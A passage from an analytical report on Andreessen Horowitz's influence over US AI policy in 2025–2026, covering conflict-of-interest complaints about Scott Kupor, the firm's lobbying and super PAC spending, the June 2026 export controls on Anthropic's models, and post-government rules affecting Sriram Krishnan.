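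Tech Force is a harder test of his claim. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in at least three of the partners, Coinbase, OpenAI and xAI. Partners can recruit people with government experience, and their own employees can learn how agencies work. But Apple, Google, Nvidia and Oracle are partners too, so the list doesn't seem chosen to suit the firm. In April 2026 Kupor told Rogelberg that he would not "dismiss" the risk of conflicts in the program. He said OPM would not put former private-sector employees in a position to make purchasing decisions.

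The most specific complaint concerns Kupor's shares in the trading company Robinhood. NOTUS's *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* (2026) reported that he had promoted the company as a Tech Force partner in December 2025 while he had a financial interest in it. In June 2026 he sold between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of its stock. An OPM spokesperson replied that he had agreed to every divestment the government's ethics office proposed, and that the office had not proposed Robinhood because OPM had no financial relationship with the company.

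In August, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked OPM's inspector general to investigate. Its *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) cites a criminal law that bars officials from taking a substantial part in a matter in which they have a financial interest, but acknowledges that Kupor's ethics agreement didn't explicitly require him to sell his Robinhood holdings. OPM's reply is incomplete because the ethics review took place months before Tech Force existed. Whether Kupor broke the law would depend on how involved he was in choosing Robinhood and whether the partnership could affect the company's finances. Neither NOTUS nor CREW alleges that Andreessen Horowitz gained anything.

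There is no evidence here that Kupor steered a contract to one of Andreessen Horowitz's companies or that the firm profited from his work. OPM's workforce chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI, in which the firm has a stake, but one agency's chatbot can make almost no difference to OpenAI's revenue. Kupor's hiring memo could matter more because it encourages every agency to use AI, which may increase demand for products that the firm's companies sell. However, the memo doesn't direct agencies to any company, and OPM is adding AI features to its own software, which may compete with those products.

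## How much influence did the firm have, and what do critics and defenders say?

The best evidence of Andreessen Horowitz's influence on AI policy concerns Collin McCune, its chief lobbyist in Washington, who has no federal post. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, Bloomberg, February 2026) reported that McCune was regularly the first person outside government whom top White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress called about AI. According to a16z's *Collin McCune*, he had worked in Congress for more than a decade and had risen to deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee.

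### The calls to McCune

The report makes several claims about the firm, all from people who spoke anonymously. Some have much better support than others.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Officials regularly called McCune first | Current and former White House and congressional aides |
| McCune helped organize an attempt to block state AI laws through a defense bill | A senior Republican aide |
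| The firm helped draft the December 2025 order against state AI laws | One person close to the White House |
| The firm could veto almost any AI proposal | One former White House official |
| Republican leaders in Congress took the firm's roadmap as their starting point for a federal AI law | Two congressional aides involved in the preparations |

The claim about the calls has the broadest support, since it comes from people in both Congress and the White House. But it shows only that officials wanted to know what the firm thought.

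McCune used that access in late 2025, when Republicans in Congress considered adding a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. The aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that McCune supported the idea and helped coordinate with David Sacks, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. The attempt failed despite their support.

Trump then signed his order, which echoes a legal argument the firm had been promoting. Under the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that courts derive from the Constitution, states may not unduly burden trade between states even where Congress has passed no law. The firm argued that state regulation of the national AI market imposes such a burden. The similarity offers some support for the claim that the firm helped draft the order, but government lawyers could have reached the same argument on their own.

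The claim that the firm had a veto is the weakest, because it rests on one person's account and the report gives no example of a White House proposal that the firm stopped. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that only Trump had a veto, and McCune said that Trump alone had made the administration's AI policy. Both statements are true of formal authority, but they don't address whether officials dropped ideas the firm disliked.

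The firm seems to have had an effect of its own in Congress. Microsoft and Amazon had told lawmakers they were willing to compromise on federal AI standards, while Andreessen Horowitz rejected proposals that would impose significant new rules on AI development. This sometimes frustrated the larger companies' lobbyists. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, answered that big companies can afford to compromise because they have lawyers and compliance budgets.

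Having allies in office helped McCune too. Sacks often met the firm's lobbyists, and congressional aides were more willing to deal with them because of the firm's reputation for being close to him and to Sriram Krishnan. Krishnan's job could therefore have helped the firm even if he never did anything on its behalf. Marc Andreessen also often spoke to Trump by phone and kept in touch with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

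### Lobbying and campaign money

The firm spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024 and far more than other venture capital firms, according to disclosures cited by Birnbaum and Seddiq. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $660,000, somewhat below its quarterly average for 2025.

The Revolving Door Project's profile of Andreessen gives a total of $6.24 million for 2023 to 2025, which fits these figures. Its profile of Krishnan gives only $100,000 for 2024 and $30,000 for 2023. Each of those amounts is probably a fee to one outside lobbying firm, because the issues listed beside them match the work of two such firms in the Andreessen profile.

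McCune signed the firm's filing for the first quarter of 2025 (US Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2025), which covers the weeks when the administration was collecting comments for the AI Action Plan. The firm reported lobbying both houses of Congress on AI, but it listed the White House only under finance and crypto. This is weak evidence that the firm stayed away from the White House on AI. Comments in a public consultation don't count as lobbying, and the filing names only four staff lobbyists, so it would probably not include a phone call between Andreessen and Trump. It also predates the events in Bloomberg's report.

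Lobbying budgets are a poor measure of influence. An August 2025 article, *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, noted that Peter Thiel's Founders Fund reports little or no federal lobbying but has unusually good access to the Pentagon and the White House. Andreessen Horowitz also had plenty of competition. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues at some point in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.

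The founders have put far more money into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money to candidates. It was part of a $100 million network that started in August 2025 to oppose what it considers unnecessary AI regulation. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million that year, according to election filings reported in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By April 2026, they had given another $25 million between them. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the $50 million as four personal donations. The Revolving Door Project instead lists $25 million from Andreessen and $50 million from the firm, which appears to count some money twice.

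That $50 million is about 14 times what the firm spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The firm has also given $47.5 million to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, and its affiliates for the 2026 elections, on top of $47 million in 2024. In spring 2025, Andreessen gave $3 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump.

Leading the Future can influence politicians who have never met McCune. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored an AI safety law and then ran for Congress. A former colleague of the founders argued in an opinion article, *We Can’t Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, that the group exists to intimidate politicians who take too much interest in governing AI. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI safety group, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that everyone Gandhi had spoken to felt threatened by the money. That fear helps explain the firm's influence in Congress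 and the states more than its influence on the White House, since Trump can't run again.

### Investors and their own holdings

The Revolving Door Project mainly objects that investors shaped rules affecting their own investments. It says that Sacks, who has extensive AI and crypto holdings, steered policy to benefit the industry. Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in at least 142 AI companies, and about 40% of its new capital in 2026 was going into AI. The project considers Andreessen's seat on the president's science council a way to lobby Trump "without the need for lobbyist intermediaries".

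In one of its examples, the firm lobbied the Department of Health and Human Services, and in December 2025 the department proposed to stop requiring developers of health software to disclose how they build and test their AI tools and what risks the tools may pose to patients. The proposal would suit companies that sell such tools. But the administration was cutting regulation throughout the government, so the timing doesn't show that the lobbying made a difference.

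Defenders reply that the government needs people who understand the technology, and that many of them work or invest in the industry. Desai said that Trump and his advisers had always listened to business leaders but that the only special interest guiding them was the American people's. The government does need expertise. When Thomas Lind, an adviser to the national cyber director, prepared to leave in June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that the administration was losing more of the little technical knowledge it had.

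Ethics rules also applied to Krishnan while he was in office, including the criminal conflict-of-interest law that CREW cited in its complaint about Kupor. But that law doesn't bar officials from agreeing with a former employer, and Krishnan could have followed every rule and still favored the policies he had supported as an investor. Citing ethics rules is therefore a better reply to the accusation of self-dealing than to the worry that the government was hearing mostly from one side.

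Critics also doubt that the firm speaks for small companies. It has invested in 10 of the 15 most valuable private companies with venture funding, according to PitchBook data in the Bloomberg report, and it hasn't lobbied for antitrust action against the largest technology companies. When Bores was writing his bill, he asked the firm's policy staff how to define small, medium and large AI developers, so that the strictest rules would apply only to the largest. The firm suggested counting a developer as small if its AI products brought in up to $50 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with its argument about startups that can't afford a lawyer. Bores said this threshold would exempt practically every company in the world.

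### The populist right

Some of the earliest opposition to Krishnan came from Trump's own supporters. After Trump named him in December 2024, the activist Laura Loomer and the former congressman Matt Gaetz attacked the choice, according to a Chinese financial news article, 金融界's *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026). Loomer and Gaetz had long criticized visa programs for skilled technology workers. Krishnan had moved from India in 2007 and become an American citizen in 2016. American Kahani's *Sriram Krishnan Departs the White House* (2026) describes the backlash as "racially charged". Elon Musk and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, defended Krishnan, and Trump kept him.

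This dispute had little to do with Andreessen Horowitz's AI program. The populists later challenged the firm more directly, and more successfully, by campaigning against efforts to block state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, Republican governors and pro-Trump influencers joined child-safety groups and kept a measure blocking those laws out of Trump's tax bill, defeating the firm's side in a Republican-controlled Congress.

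The firm and its allies answer that America is in a race with China and that different AI rules in each state would hold back American startups. Horowitz said in a July 2024 podcast that Trump had told the founders, "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win." Andreessen wrote on X in November 2025 that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." Krishnan, who attended the signing of the December order, said the order would protect AI companies from "onerous state laws."

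The cost of complying with many different laws is a good reason to have one national standard, but it doesn't determine how strict that standard should be. A populist who distrusts technology companies could accept a single set of rules if it were strict enough. The China argument also doesn't rebut the objection to skilled immigration, because a country racing to build AI would presumably want more foreign engineers.

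### Safety and child protection

Advocates of AI safety and child protection say the firm has helped remove or weaken oversight. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, as Andreessen and others had urged. The firm also lobbied against California's AB 1064, a bill to protect children from harmful AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Bores's safety law in December 2025, but in a much narrower form after lobbying by the firm, OpenAI and others. Newsom and Hochul are Democrats, so not all of the firm's successes depend on its friends in the Trump administration.

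In the podcast episode *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025) gave the firm's usual answer, which is to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. Horowitz had made a similar argument in the 2024 podcast, comparing rules on future AI systems to outlawing cars because someone might one day build a 500-mile-an-hour car that nobody can control.

The firm's December roadmap also included child protections and a transparency standard. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the firm's campaign against state laws, objected that the standard would require developers to disclose only the most basic information about their products. He also called the firm possibly the most powerful single lobbying organization of recent years. Groups like his have some reason to exaggerate a powerful opponent's influence, but his assessment fits what the congressional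 aides said.

The firm's approach relies on existing law, which works best when someone misuses a model and the authorities can find and punish that person. When a chatbot harms a child, there may be no such person, and the question becomes whether consumer-protection law applies to the company that made it. The approach is weaker still against a model that can break into computer systems, because punishing the attacker afterwards may not undo the damage. In 2026 the risk of such attacks persuaded senior officials to intervene before companies released their models.

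### The June 2026 measures

Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026. The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws alarmed officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried about the financial system. In early June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most capable models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) says this access lasts up to 30 days and notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

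On June 12, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, which forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other AI companies. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare.

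The new controls suggest that the firm had no veto over AI policy, since they went well beyond the safety reporting under Biden that it had objected to. They weren't all bad for its investments, which include Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI, but the limits on GPT-5.6 affected OpenAI directly. The South China Morning Post reported that Trump was also considering having the government acquire stakes in AI companies, which was also far from the light regulation the firm had asked for.

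The people in charge had also changed. Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and Krishnan was about to leave. Axios named Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles among the people now leading on AI. Bessent was the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, and he clashed with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Lutnick had offered Scott Kupor a job on the recommendation of Andreessen Horowitz's founders, but that connection evidently didn't prevent the letter.

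It is hard to tell whether policy changed because the firm's allies had left or because Mythos had made the danger more obvious, since both happened within a few months. The change was also incomplete. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on overriding state AI laws, was still in the White House and, according to Axios, was continuing their work.

### Did the founders want access more than a policy?

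On June 29, after the June measures, Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reported finding no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted supporting Trump. It argued that the founders had always wanted access and had used policy as the excuse.

Techdirt, a technology blog strongly hostile to both men, relied mainly on their podcast from July 2024. In it, the two men complained that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and that Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had ignored at least half a dozen requests. They had in fact met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. By contrast, they spoke warmly of the Bedminster dinner and their friendship with Trump's family.

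The article also quotes Jason Calacanis, an investor who knows many of the people involved. Asked why Silicon Valley had been so upset with Biden, Calacanis said, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." He added that he was explaining how business people think, not giving his own view.

Access clearly mattered to the founders, but Techdirt's conclusion goes too far. Calacanis doesn't speak for the firm, and he said that people with access can shape policy, which makes access a means to an end. The founders also discussed policy in the same podcast, including the repeal of Biden's AI order, which they got. Horowitz said then, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." Someone who holds that view could have accepted tighter controls after Mythos. But the founders' silence is also what one would expect if they disliked the controls and didn't want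 to lose their access to Trump.

### Krishnan's fund and the rules for former officials

The $500 million AI venture fund that Krishnan is raising would invest in companies past their earliest stage, The Information reported in October 2026. He would be its only general partner, according to 金融界, and would focus on American companies in national security and cybersecurity. The fund would look for businesses that could work closely with the government, as aerospace companies do with NASA. One potential investor said Krishnan's policy experience would be valuable to companies facing complicated regulation. The fund was still being prepared, though one source expected it to start investing by the end of the year.

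Many of his colleagues also went back to the industry. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, was seeking $1 billion for a new fund. Sihao Huang, a senior official in the White House science office, joined Anthropic, and Lind went to OpenAI.

Federal law restricts former officials but does not rule out a fund like Krishnan's. Section 207 of the criminal code permanently bars them from representing anyone else before the government in a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part while in office. It would probably stop Krishnan from representing Google, Microsoft or xAI in dealings with the government over the early-access agreements he helped broker. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their former agency, but whether this covers Krishnan depends on his pay and type of appointment.

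The permanent ban doesn't extend to general policies like the AI Action Plan, and section 207 doesn't stop a former official from investing in AI companies. The conflict-of-interest law that applied to Krishnan in office covers government employees, including temporary ones, but not an informal adviser without an appointment. As an outside adviser, Krishnan could therefore advise the White House on AI policy while investing in companies affected by that policy.
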